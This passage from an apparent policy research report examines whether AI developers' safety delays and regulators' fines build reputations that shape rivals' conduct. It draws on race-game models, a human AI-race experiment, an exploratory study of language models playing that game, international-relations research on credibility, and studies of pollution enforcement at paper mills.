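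If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, both will stop. By the time the technology is so dangerous that a firm with no rivals would stop, either firm can do so knowing that the other will see it and have no reason to continue. The argument extends to more than two firms.

The incentive to stop first weakens if news travels slowly, because each firm would then rather wait until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped. If news is slow enough, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

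Fudenberg and Koh also consider two firms that would each be willing to stop at the outset if the other did, but that suspect each other of being the kind that never stops, much as Kreps and Wilson's observers suspected an enforcer of being strong. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, stopping immediately and racing forever are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. A public delay that raised Birch's trust from very low to low would therefore achieve nothing, while a slightly bigger rise might make stopping possible.

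Faster detection doesn't always help. At intermediate levels of trust, it can let a firm lose little by waiting to see whether its rival stops, and this can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once. That equilibrium returns only when detection becomes even faster.

### Pacing along a safety threshold

AI companies can pause and start again, as Anthropic plans to after its delay. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this, each choosing its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it there is a risk, which stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead.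 A firm that pauses above the threshold remains at risk until the threshold catches up, because the models it has already built are still dangerous.

In the "pacing profile", one possible way to play, a firm that is ahead races until it is a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the threshold, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. If safety is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to disaster in the meantime. A firm that is behind always races. Once the two are level, they advance together at the speed of the threshold, pausing first if they are a little above it.

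The follower races even though the arrangement is meant to slow development. Only the leading firm's capability creates risk, so the follower can raise its profits without adding to the danger. Its speed also shortens the leader's wait, which makes the leader more willing to pause.

This makes real behaviour harder to interpret. If one company paused and a weaker one sped up, they might be racing or in the early stage of cooperation. An outsider could tell which only once the weaker company caught up, because it would then slow down if the two were cooperating.

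#### When pacing works

Whether the firms can sustain pacing depends on how the gains from racing compare with the risk. Each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's capability lowers that profit at a rate β, where α is larger than β. If both firms race instead of pacing, each gains an extra 1 − *g* units of capability per unit of time, which adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to the growth rate of its profit.

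On the other side is the "effective hazard". This is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risk. Fudenberg and Koh found three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level on the threshold cannot keep pacing forever in an equilibrium where behaviour depends only on their current positions.
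- If it is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

The upper limit reflects what a leader gives up by slowing down alone. Against a rival that always races, the leader loses (1 − *g*)α in growth but avoids the hazard for a while. If the hazard is large enough, slowing down is worthwhile even though the rival will not follow.

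In the middle region, Alder and Birch would both be better off pacing together. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, this region lies between effective hazards of 0.5 and 1. But suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the leader starts on the threshold, slightly ahead of a rival that always races. Slowing down until the rival catches up gives the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, while racing immediately gives it 0.3448. Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by only about 1.5%, but that is enough to deter a firm that maximizes profit.

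Pacing is stable once both firms expect it, because if one speeds up, the other sees this and soon races too. This removes most of the payoff from racing alone, which is the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, and makes the situation closer to an assurance game.

That protection gets weaker if firms keep their best models secret. If a model becomes public only after a lag *L*, a firm can secretly build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. For example, if safety advances at half the speed of racing (*g* = 0.5), a six-month lag allows a lead worth three months of full-speed development. In roughly the middle region, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough, but racing is an equilibrium at any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an embedded evaluator could help by shortening the lag.

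Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that information usually makes a race more dangerous. The two results are compatible because teams use information differently in the two models. In Armstrong and colleagues' earlier model, teams use it to decide whether a single gamble is worth taking, whereas in the later model they use it to catch each other cheating while there is still time to respond.

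Faster progress on safety favours pacing. For example, if the risk is a constant 0.9 above the threshold, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper limit from 1 to 0.8. The risk then exceeds the limit, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. If the risk grows gradually from zero, even very fast safety progress may not rule out racing.

The model clearly explains why a developer might be right to slow down in one case and wrong in another, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the firms will reach or which region the AI industry is in now. In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other, so a show of resolve, or a promise to slow down if others do, could make the most difference there. Unlike the firms in the model, real developers plainly disagree about how large the risk is.

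### Leading by example

If developers disagree about the risk, Birch may learn something from Alder's delay about the danger as well as about Alder. Benjamin Hermalin's *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (1998) shows how learning from a leader's actions can make others follow. In his model, the leader knows more than the rest of the team about how much their effort will achieve. The leader always wants the others to work hard, so they can't trust what the leader says. They follow when they see the leader working hard, because that work would be wasted if the effort were pointless.

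For example, suppose there are two developers, Alder and Birch, and each piece of safety work takes 1 unit of effort from the developer that does it and benefits both equally. The benefit to each, measured in the same units, is equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5, and only Alder knows which. Birch expects 0.75 on average, so it wouldn't do the work on its own. If Birch sees Alder do the work, it can rule out 0. The average of the other two values is 1.125, so Birch now does the work too. Alder has reason to go first even when the benefit is 0.75, because it puts in 1 unit of effort and gets 0.75 from its own work and another 0.75 from Birch's.

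If both developers know from the start that the benefit is 0.75, the example has no effect. Birch would lose 0.25 by following, so it doesn't, and Alder has no reason to begin.

Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund (2007) tested this in *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games*. Letting the leader move first raised contributions and earnings when only the leader knew the return on contributing, but had no effect on the totals when everybody knew it. In their setting, people seem to have followed because the leader's choice revealed information about the return, rather than to repay a favour.

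This suggests that an AI developer's delay will persuade rivals more if it plausibly reflects something the developer has found in an unreleased model. In the earlier assurance game, Birch held back when it put the chance that Alder would hold back above 1/*D*. If Alder's delay makes Birch revise *D* from 1.5 to 4, that cut-off falls from about 0.67 to 0.25. Birch would then hold back even if it still saw only a 0.3 chance that Alder would do so again. But Birch may decide that the problem is specific to Alder's model, and then it learns nothing about its own.

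### An experiment on an idealised AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play an AI race game for money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and 340 completed the study. Each played a company and was paired with a rival.

In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more that round. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, worth £2, and players who tied shared it. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by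 a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment. Players could see what their rival had done in earlier rounds.

The paper's payoff formulas show which game each treatment resembled. For players who stick to one choice throughout, the average earnings are:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5.4 | 109.4 | 61.2 |
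| 60% | 59 | 5.4 | 48.6 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 5.4 | 12.2 | 6.8 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and both players do slightly better if both choose it. At 60% and 90%, the payoffs form an assurance game, in which each player does best by matching the rival's choice. If the only options are Safe and Unsafe, a player at 60% should play Safe only if the chance that the rival plays Safe is above about 0.68. At 90%, the cut-off falls to about 0.03, so nearly everyone should play Safe.

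From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% treatments, although Fernández Domingos and Han had registered a prediction before collecting data that people would play Safe more often at 90%. Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time at 10%, a treatment the researchers added later. The second registered prediction, that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices, also failed.

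The findings about rivals deserve less confidence because they come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after these predictions had failed. The clearest finding is that people tended to match their rival. In one analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. This looks more like the assurance game than chicken, since players responded to a Safe move with restraint more often than they exploited it.

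Even this pattern is uncertain. Some pairs may have been more reckless than others from the start, which would make partners' choices resemble each other without either influencing the other. When the researchers allowed for differences between pairs, using the kind of analysis they had preregistered, the estimated effect of the rival's last move shrank by more than half and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). They warn against treating the associations as causal.

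The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose Unsafe in one version of the analysis, and only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe. The result was barely significant in that version (*p* = 0.048) and was not significant in a similar one (*p* = 0.113). In simpler versions, the effect had the opposite sign. These results are too weak to conclude that a developer overtaken by its rivals will abandon its safety promises.

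### Language models as players

A companion study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), put seven language models in the same game and compared them with the human participants over the first five rounds. Humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 73% to 83% for Google's Gemini models.

The rival's previous move best predicted what humans and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, while the gap between the players best predicted what GPT-5-nano would do. Most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour, whereas the human players varied widely.

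Such models may not understand the race well. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22% of the time. Its choices could also change when the researchers gave the same game a different story or replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with letters. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested. Cautious play by Claude in this game is not evidence that Anthropic will be cautious.

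### Do people in experiments behave like companies?

The participants in the race experiment were ordinary adults with an average age of about 28, and 44% of them were South African. They earned £2 for taking part and could win up to £5 more. None of them had investors to satisfy or a company to lose, so they may not behave as AI developers would. Experiments on students, whom economists use more often because they are cheap and convenient to recruit, have much the same problem.

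Companies might calculate more carefully than participants in a twenty-minute experiment with a few pounds at stake. If so, they would respond more strongly to the difference between a 60% and a 90% risk, and the formal models might describe them better than the experiment does. But a handful of people make the largest decisions at an AI company, and they may match a rival's behaviour for the same reasons as anyone else. Experiments like these are better at showing that a response is possible than at predicting how large it would be in an industry.

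The race experiment's rules also differ from the conditions AI developers face. A setback hurt only the winner, so the experiment didn't test the shared disaster that can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Participants couldn't announce a delay or make a promise. They played one short race against a stranger and knew exactly how likely a setback was, whereas AI developers compete with the same rivals on every new model and have to guess the risk.

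## Do governments judge each other by past firmness?

Governments face the same rivals for decades and have to guess how much each would risk, so in those respects they resemble AI developers more closely than strangers in a twenty-minute game do. They have also fought wars partly to influence one another's guesses. In 1965, a US Defense Department memo attributed 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam to protecting America's reputation (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016, *What American Credibility Myth?*). Schelling thought that the 30,000 American deaths in the Korean War were "undoubtedly worth it" because of what Soviet leaders learned to expect as a result.

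From the 1990s, some political scientists argued that such sacrifices were wasted. They thought governments worry about their own reputations but rarely use another government's record to decide whether to believe its threats.

### The sceptics' case

In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), Hopf examined the lessons that Soviet leaders drew from Vietnam and from later events in Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua. He concluded that they did not use American conduct in these places to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. If Schelling was right, they should have expected the United States to give way in Europe after watching it lose in Vietnam.

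Hopf called Iran and Nicaragua an "easy test" for deterrence theory, meaning one that the theory should have passed if it was any good, so its failure there was more damaging than failing a hard test would have been. But he also studied places where the Soviet Union had lost ground, and described the Middle East between 1967 and 1980 as "a boon for deterrence", though he thought the case showed that the theory needed expanding.

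Jonathan Mercer offered a psychological reason why a retreat might not harm a country's reputation. People can explain an action by character ("she is timid") or by situation ("she had no choice"), and only an explanation by character gives them a reason to expect the same again. Mercer argued that people tend to explain behaviour they dislike by character and behaviour they like by situation. A government is pleased when its rival backs down, so it assumes that circumstances forced it to. When the rival stands firm, the government is displeased and decides that the rival is stubborn. On this theory, a country can gain a reputation for resolve among its enemies but cannot easily lose one.

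Mercer, in *Reputation and International Politics*, tested this theory against deterrence theory in a series of crises before the First World War. Evidence that governments treated a rival's last retreat as proof of weak character would have counted against him. He later studied the Korean War, when the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, was certain that American credibility was at stake. Mercer found that leaders did worry about their reputations but were often mistaken to do so, according to a passage quoted in *America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013). *Emotion and Strategy in the Korean War* (Mercer, 2013) attributes this needless worry to emotion, which people use as evidence.

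If AI companies have the same bias, Alder's delay would be a weak signal. Birch benefits from the delay, so it would tend to assume that Alder was short of chips or had a faulty model, and would not expect Alder to hold back again. Birch would not welcome a fine, so it would tend to conclude from one that the regulator is tough. But the bias may not be universal. *Militant Islam and the Futile Fight for Reputation* (2007) disputes Mercer's theory using militant Islamists' views of American and Soviet interventions in the Muslim world. It argues that observers can take even a welcome retreat as a sign of weakness, and that bias can also keep them from seeing resolve in an enemy that stands firm.

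Daryl Press rejected the idea that governments judge one another by their records. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), he argued that a government believes a threat if its opponent has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He found that in the 1930s, Nazi leaders took British and French threats seriously when the military balance favoured Britain and France, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. The two countries' history of keeping or breaking commitments did not explain the change.

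In an earlier doctoral thesis, Press (2001) used American and British archives to study three crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. He examined whether officials judged Soviet threats by past Soviet conduct or by current power and interests. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and backed down, so American and British officials should have believed it less if past conduct mattered. Instead, Soviet credibility grew. Yet the same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations.

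### Looking for reputation before the crisis

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, argue that the sceptics looked for reputation in the wrong way. Press separated a country's record from its interests, but nobody can directly observe how much a government cares about an island or an ally, and its past behaviour is one of the best clues. An official may therefore write that the British don't care enough about a colony to fight for it, without mentioning the earlier retreats that led him to think so. Press accepted in principle that using a record to judge interests would be evidence for reputation, but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo say that in practice he paid much less attention to this indirect effect.

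They also argue that reputation should matter most before a crisis begins, because once it has begun, leaders can watch troop movements and negotiations and so learn less from the past record. Press himself claimed only that power and interests determine credibility "at least during crises", in a remark that Marquez (2014) quotes in *Daryl Press in "The Atlantic"*.

Argentina's 1982 invasion of the Falkland Islands, a British territory, illustrates both arguments. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, believed that Britain would negotiate because it had done so since the Suez crisis of 1956 and had recently abandoned 600,000 British subjects in Rhodesia. These comparisons influenced the decision to invade. A historian who read only the papers from after the invasion would see the Argentines saying that Britain did not value the islands enough to fight, but would find no direct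 evidence of how they had formed that belief. Their prediction was also wrong, since Britain fought.

This argument makes the influence of reputation hard to disprove from archives, because officials' failure to mention it is no longer evidence against it. The argument explains Press's finding on the Soviet Union less well. Officials who remembered broken threats, even without mentioning them, should have been less likely to believe the next one. Perhaps those memories did reduce Soviet credibility and growing Soviet power more than offset the loss, but showing this would require evidence from the archives.

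#### What happens to countries that yield

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used statistics to study 2,332 armed disputes between 1816 and 2001, from threats and border violations to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other.

They gave a country a bad reputation if it had yielded in a dispute without using force. The score was 1 in the year after it yielded and fell by 0.1 each year until it reached zero. They gave a country a good reputation if it had fought and won. They left out ambiguous outcomes, such as fighting and losing, because observers could see these as either weakness or determination. They also controlled for military strength, distance, alliances, democracy, great-power status and how many disputes the target had been in during the past decade. They included past disputes because a country that gets into many has more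 chances both to yield and to be challenged.

| Country's record | Comparison | Difference in the risk of a new challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded last year | Had not yielded in ten years | More than twice as high |
| Yielded last year, leaving out challenges from the opponent it yielded to | Had not yielded in ten years | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year | Had not yielded over territory in ten years | More than fifteen times as high, for new territorial disputes |
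| No military victory in ten years | Won a fight last year | 50% higher |

The 60% figure is the most relevant to this report's question because it covers countries that watched the retreat without taking part in it. They seem to have learned from it, though less than the opponent did. The territorial figure is harder to interpret because some of the increase may come from the same neighbour continuing an old quarrel by demanding more land.

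These are relative risks. The dataset contains only about 12 or 13 disputes a year worldwide, so even if a typical country's risk of being challenged by a typical rival doubled, a challenge would still be very unlikely.

### The critics' rejoinder

In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objects that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo never measured reputation. They define it as what other states believe about a country's willingness to risk war, but their data record who won or yielded. She thinks they have shown only that states good at winning disputes get into fewer of them. Treating the results as evidence about reputation would require assuming that every government drew the same lesson from each dispute, even though the countries involved often cannot agree on who won.

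Her objection about measurement is fair, but it doesn't rule out Press's explanation. Suppose a political crisis leaves a government unable to fight for a few years. It yields to one neighbour, and the next year another neighbour, which can see the crisis for itself, makes a demand. The data would then show a correlation between yielding and being challenged later, even if the second neighbour had never heard of the first dispute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo found that the correlation remained after they adjusted for lasting differences between pairs of countries, but that adjustment cannot remove the effect of a temporary weakness.

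Pfundstein Chamberlain studied American threats meant to make other states change their behaviour. She found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States always carried out such threats in crises if the target refused to comply. Yet after the Cold War these threats failed more often than not. In 2003, the Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein believed the United States would attack and resisted anyway.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also cite Saddam as evidence for their side. He doubted that Americans would tolerate heavy casualties, and he pointed to their departure from Lebanon after an attack killed US marines there in 1983. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests, because Pfundstein Chamberlain distinguishes a willingness to start military action from a willingness to bear its costs and a willingness to inflict violence. Saddam seems to have thought that the United States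 would start a war but not accept the casualties needed to finish it, and he based at least part of that judgement on its record. A regulator could have a similar problem if companies expected it to open an investigation but not to spend five years in court.

### Experiments on leaders and countries

Survey experiments randomly assign people to read different versions of the same story, so they can show what observers would have believed if a country had stood firm instead of yielding, which historical records cannot. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth used this method in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* to test whether a reputation belongs to a leader or to a country.

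In August 2014, the researchers recruited 1,804 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants read about two unnamed countries in a territorial dispute and estimated the chance that Country A would back down. The descriptions varied in whether A had stood firm or backed down in its last two disputes, whether the same leader was in power and how much control that leader had over foreign policy. They also varied in whether A was stronger or weaker than its opponent.

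People put the chance that country A would stand firm at 35% if it had backed down before and 80% if it had stood firm. The record mattered whatever the balance of power. When the leader had complete control over foreign policy, a firm record raised the estimate by 51 percentage points if the same leader was still in office and by 28 points if a new one had taken over. When the leader had very little control, that 23-point gap shrank to 16 points.

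A second experiment, in February 2015, used a longer and more realistic story about a confrontation between the United States and Iran. A record of Iranian firmness raised the estimated chance that Iran would stand firm from 32% to 66%. Keeping the same leader added 11 percentage points if the leader was influential and 5 if not.

Both experiments suggest that a country's reputation survives a change of leader but weakens somewhat. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also found that countries whose leaders had yielded kept facing more challenges under new leaders, but they detected no weakening. If companies work the same way, Anthropic would keep some of its reputation for restraint if Amodei left, but less if rivals thought he had made the decisions alone.

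The size of these effects is less convincing than their direction. Participants read a plain statement of the country's record just before answering, whereas a minister may have forgotten the record or disagree about what happened. The researchers did not vary how much the territory mattered to A, so the experiments cannot show how much a record would count once people knew that. Renshon and colleagues say that researchers should establish whether an effect exists, and in which direction, before estimating its size. They expect leaders to reason more carefully than the public, but that remains a guess because leaders seldom take surveys.

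Observers may also adjust their own resolve. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* describes a dynamic resembling the game of chicken, in which one side may become less determined when it thinks the other is more determined, which encourages the other side further. The paper found evidence of such reasoning in a survey experiment.

### When one dispute is a guide to another

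In *Fighting for Credibility*, Harvey and Mitton (2015) argue that a government's past conduct, along with its power and interests, affects whether its threats are believed, and that lessons from one dispute sometimes carry over to another. In their account, lessons from American conduct in Bosnia influenced the Kosovo conflict of 1999, and lessons from Iraq later helped persuade Syria to give up chemical weapons. They complain that Hopf, Mercer and Press refuted a theory no serious scholar holds, that past conduct alone decides whether a threat is believed.

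The Syrian case shows that it can be hard to say whether a government has demonstrated resolve. President Obama had warned that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". After the Syrian army killed about 1,400 people with sarin gas in August 2013, he prepared air strikes, then accepted a deal in which Syria agreed to surrender the weapons. Harvey and Mitton count his threat as a success. Obama's critics thought that by not bombing Syria he encouraged Russia to invade Ukraine the following year. Observers who disagree this much about one event will not all change their expectations in the same direction.

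Even scholars who think reputation matters see limits to its effects. In Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data, yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller effect on later territorial challenges, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.067). Sartori (2016) argues on theoretical grounds in *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* that if a country's willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes, later challengers learn too little from its past conduct to be affected by it. But a small chance of change can make a country do more to maintain its reputation, because it may need that reputation when its resolve has fallen. For the same reason, a developer that expects to be short of money next year might make a point of keeping its promises now.

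### Firmness that uses up resolve

Schwartz argues in *Dovish Reputation Theory* that standing firm can damage a country's reputation for resolve. A war with heavy losses may leave the country's public and leaders reluctant to fight another. If foreign governments notice this reluctance, they will expect less resolve from the country than before.

Schwartz ran survey experiments on the public and on members of the British Parliament, analysed party manifestos and data on armed disputes, and studied the First World War and the first Iraq war. He found that backing down damages a reputation for resolve, other things being equal. But fighting can damage it too, and the harm from visible war-weariness can equal or exceed the benefit of not backing down.

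According to the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Practice*, Schwartz expects war-weariness to be more likely if a war costs a great deal, ends in defeat, aims to overthrow a government or involves few direct security interests. The Vietnam War, which the United States fought largely for its reputation, had most of these features.

The theory differs from the chain-store model, in which punishing one violator leaves the regulator just as able to punish the next. A real regulator that spends years suing a developer and loses may have neither the budget nor the political support for another case. Likewise, a developer whose first delay lost customers and uncovered no danger might find it harder to justify a second one to investors. Schwartz studied wars, so it is unclear whether postponing a product can exhaust a company in this way.

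### How AI differs from a military dispute

Of these conditions, repeated contact applies best to developers and regulators, since the same few developers deal repeatedly with each other and with their regulators. But their situations may not stay similar for long. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo assume that a reputation fades over ten years, while a developer's competitive lead, funding and leadership can all change within a year. By Sartori's reasoning, an old act of restraint might then be a poor guide to the next decision.

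A developer can see only part of what is at stake for a rival. It can see that a delay costs the rival sales, but it cannot easily see the test results that led to the delay. Governments can usually see which land is in dispute and estimate the size of an army. If Press is right, a developer will pay more attention to whether the rival can afford to wait than to whether the rival has waited before. But without better evidence, it may have to rely on the rival's record more than a government would.

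In these studies, resolve means a willingness to risk war, but regulators do not punish by force. A target can resist even a threat it fully believes, as Saddam did, while a company that loses in court has far less scope to defy the result. The law also limits what a regulator can do. Its resolve therefore matters mainly in deciding whether to bring a case and how long to pursue it.

A developer's promise to hold back is even less like a military threat. A country that yields gives an opponent something it demanded, so others may make demands too. Alder's delay is not a concession to Birch, so the higher risk of challenges after yielding is not evidence of whether Birch will race. Research on alliances is more relevant. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that countries that keep their alliance commitments attract more partners and get better terms than those that break them. But allies benefit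 from working with a reliable partner, and a competing developer may benefit just as much from getting ahead of one.

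## Does punishing one firm make other firms comply?

Regulators fine companies far more often than governments go to war, and the records of fines are much easier to compare. In the United States, every large factory that discharges waste into a river must report the amount each month, and a regulator can fine it for exceeding its limit. Economists have used these reports to study whether fining one factory makes others pollute less, an effect usually called general deterrence.

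### Fines on American paper mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. State agencies regulated most of the mills, and regional offices of the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated the rest. The study covers water pollution from organic waste, which uses up oxygen as it decays, and from suspended solids.

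In an average month, just over 2% of the mills broke a limit. The mills committed 423 violations in all, for which regulators imposed only 24 fines. The fines ranged from $500 to $600,000 and averaged $48,000. Of the 23 authorities in the sample, 15 imposed no fines.

Shimshack and Ward looked at whether each mill broke a limit in each month from 1990 to 1996. They also looked at whether, in the previous 12 months, the mill's regulator had fined any mill in the state, including that one, and whether it had fined that mill in particular. The statewide variable captures the response that all the mills share, and the mill-specific variable captures any additional response by the fined mill. If fines affected only the mills that paid them, the mill-specific variable would account for the whole effect.

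The shared response alone cut the statewide violation rate by about 64% in the year after a fine. Adding the fined mill's extra response brought the reduction to 67%, but that extra response was too small to distinguish from zero. In a state with ten mills and an average record, a reduction of this size would take violations from two or three a year to about one. In the example of Alder and Birch, Birch seems to have learned nearly as much from Alder's fine as Alder did.

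The effect faded quickly. In the second year after a fine, the estimated reduction was only 27% and too imprecise to rule out zero. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, by comparison, assumed that a country's reputation for yielding takes ten years to disappear. The mills had good reason to discount old fines, because state agencies' budgets and political backing can change from one year to the next.

Regulators also took 44 formal actions that cost the mills no money directly, such as notices of noncompliance and orders to fix a problem. Shimshack and Ward could detect no effect of these actions on any mill. They think this is because the actions were not meaningful penalties. Such actions are also weak signals of resolve, since a regulator that would never go through with a fine can still send a notice. An additional inspection reduced violations at the inspected mill, but by much less than an additional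 fine did.

### Could something else explain the fall?

Because strict states might have cleaner mills to begin with, Shimshack and Ward relied mainly on changes over time at the same mills, controlling for the season, the price of paper and national trends. A cruder check produced a similar result, with statewide violation rates 62% lower in the year after a fine than in other years.

Timing is a more serious problem, because regulators tend to issue fines after a bad spell, and bad spells often end by themselves. Shimshack and Ward (2007), in *Enforcement and over-compliance*, address this in a larger sample of mills by comparing pollution after a fine with each mill's own average, instead of with the bad spell before the fine. A return to normal could not explain a fall below that average, and they found no sign that unusually good months tend to follow bad ones. When they reassigned the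 fines at random among all the mills in the sample, the effect disappeared, which suggests that nationwide events did not cause it.

A mill that fears punishment might also pollute as much as before and falsify its reports. But employees have a reason not to do this, because they can go to prison for falsifying reports, whereas the company pays the fine for pollution. Mills also reported much the same compliance whether or not an inspector was present. This is only indirect evidence that the reports were honest, because a mill could temporarily cut its pollution for the inspector's visit.

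These checks can't exclude every change within a single state, such as a new governor pushing for both tougher fines and better water treatment. The 2005 result also rests on fines by only eight authorities, and its calculation of statistical uncertainty treats mills in the same state as independent even though they all saw the same fine. The true reduction could easily be well below two-thirds.

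No one measured what the mills believed. Shimshack and Ward infer from the other mills' response that the fine changed the regulator's reputation. That is a reasonable interpretation, but the fine could also have led nearby mills to hire a better engineer or drawn local campaigners' attention to them.

### Mills that were already within the law

Most mills in the later study were well below their limits, releasing on average 38% of the organic waste and 31% of the solids their permits allowed. Under the simple rule that a firm complies when the expected fine exceeds its gain from a violation, such mills had no reason to react when a regulator fined another firm.

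In the year after one mill was fined, the other mills in the state cut their organic waste by about 6% and their solids by about 8%. Both cleaner and dirtier mills released less, although the dirtier ones generally made larger cuts.

According to Shimshack and Ward, this happens because mills cannot fully control what they release. Many use bacteria to break down waste in outdoor ponds, and a change in temperature or acidity can stop the bacteria from working properly. Mills that typically released less than half of their limit still committed about half of all organic waste violations.

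Suppose a mill has a 3% chance of breaking its pollution limit in any month and could cut this to 1% by spending $300 a month more on maintenance. A fine would cost it $100,000. If its managers think the regulator fines 5% of violations, they can expect the maintenance to save 0.02 × 0.05 × $100,000 = $100 a month on average, which is less than it costs. If they raise that estimate to 20% after a neighbouring mill is fined, the expected saving rises to $400 a month and the maintenance is worth buying. The maintenance also reduces the mill's pollution in months when it would have stayed within the limit anyway.

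The data partly support this explanation. Mills that faced a greater risk of accidentally exceeding their limit for organic waste responded more strongly to fines on other mills. Solids alone showed no such pattern, probably because the same treatment removes both pollutants and mills were mainly worried about the organic waste. An AI developer that cannot fully predict how its model will behave after release has a similar reason to keep a margin of safety, if a regulator would hold it responsible for accidents.

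### When a fine helps a competitor

The mills also compete for customers, which can weaken deterrence. Suppose two mills sell the same paper, and the price in dollars per unit is 12 minus their combined output. Each unit costs $3 to make. If each mill chooses the output that maximizes its profit given the other's output, both make 3 units.

Now suppose a regulator's scrutiny raises the first mill's cost to $4.50 per unit. The first mill cuts its output to 2 units, the price rises from $6 to $6.50, and the second mill raises its output to 3.5 units. If pollution rises in proportion to output, the second mill's pollution increases by half as much as the first mill's falls.

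Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack (2017), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, combined this effect with the regulator's reputation. They simulated ten competing factories and found that greater pressure on one factory barely reduced total pollution if it did not make the others fear the regulator, because the others polluted more. If the others do fear the regulator, those in the same state have a reason to pollute less as well as a reason to produce more. Factories in another state, under a different regulator, have only the reason to produce more.

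To test this, Evans and colleagues studied 415 factories that made paper, chemicals, petroleum products or steel, mostly in the eastern half of the United States, between 1998 and 2006. They estimated how much each factory's pollution changed in the year after a fine on another factory:

| Location and industry of the other factory | Change in pollution |
|---|---|
| Same state, same industry | 9–13% lower |
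| Same state, different industry | 2–4% lower |
| Different state within 600 miles, same industry | 3–4% higher |

The increase at each factory in other states is small, but it occurs at many factories. A typical fine affected about 32 other factories in the same state and 35 competitors in nearby states. By a rough calculation that treats all these factories as equal in size, the increase outside the state offset about 68% of the reduction that the fine produced at other factories inside it.

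The evidence for the increase is weaker than the evidence for the reduction. Evans and colleagues could not observe how much each factory produced, so they inferred the shift in output from pollution. Only one of their four main estimates of the increase was statistically significant at the 5% level. But the pattern fits their explanation. The increase was larger among companies with a single factory, so it did not come only from big companies moving production between sites. They also found no increase at competitors more than 700 miles away, which were less likely to sell to the same customers.

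Evans and colleagues found that a fine cut violations by 25% to 50% at other factories in the same state and industry, even after accounting for events that affect all factories in a state. This lends some support to the earlier study of mills.

After a company was fined, factories in its industry cut pollution more than other factories in the same state. This contradicts the simplest version of Evans and colleagues' theory, in which all factories in a state fear the regulator equally. In that case, factories in the fined company's industry should have cut pollution less than the others, because they had customers to gain. Evans and colleagues suggest that managers learn more from a fine on a company like their own.

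#### Customers in common

AI developers also compete for many of the same customers. If a fine forces one developer, Alder, to withdraw a model for three months, its competitor Birch can win some of Alder's business. Birch then has to weigh these new sales against a greater fear of being punished next, unless it is outside the regulator's reach.

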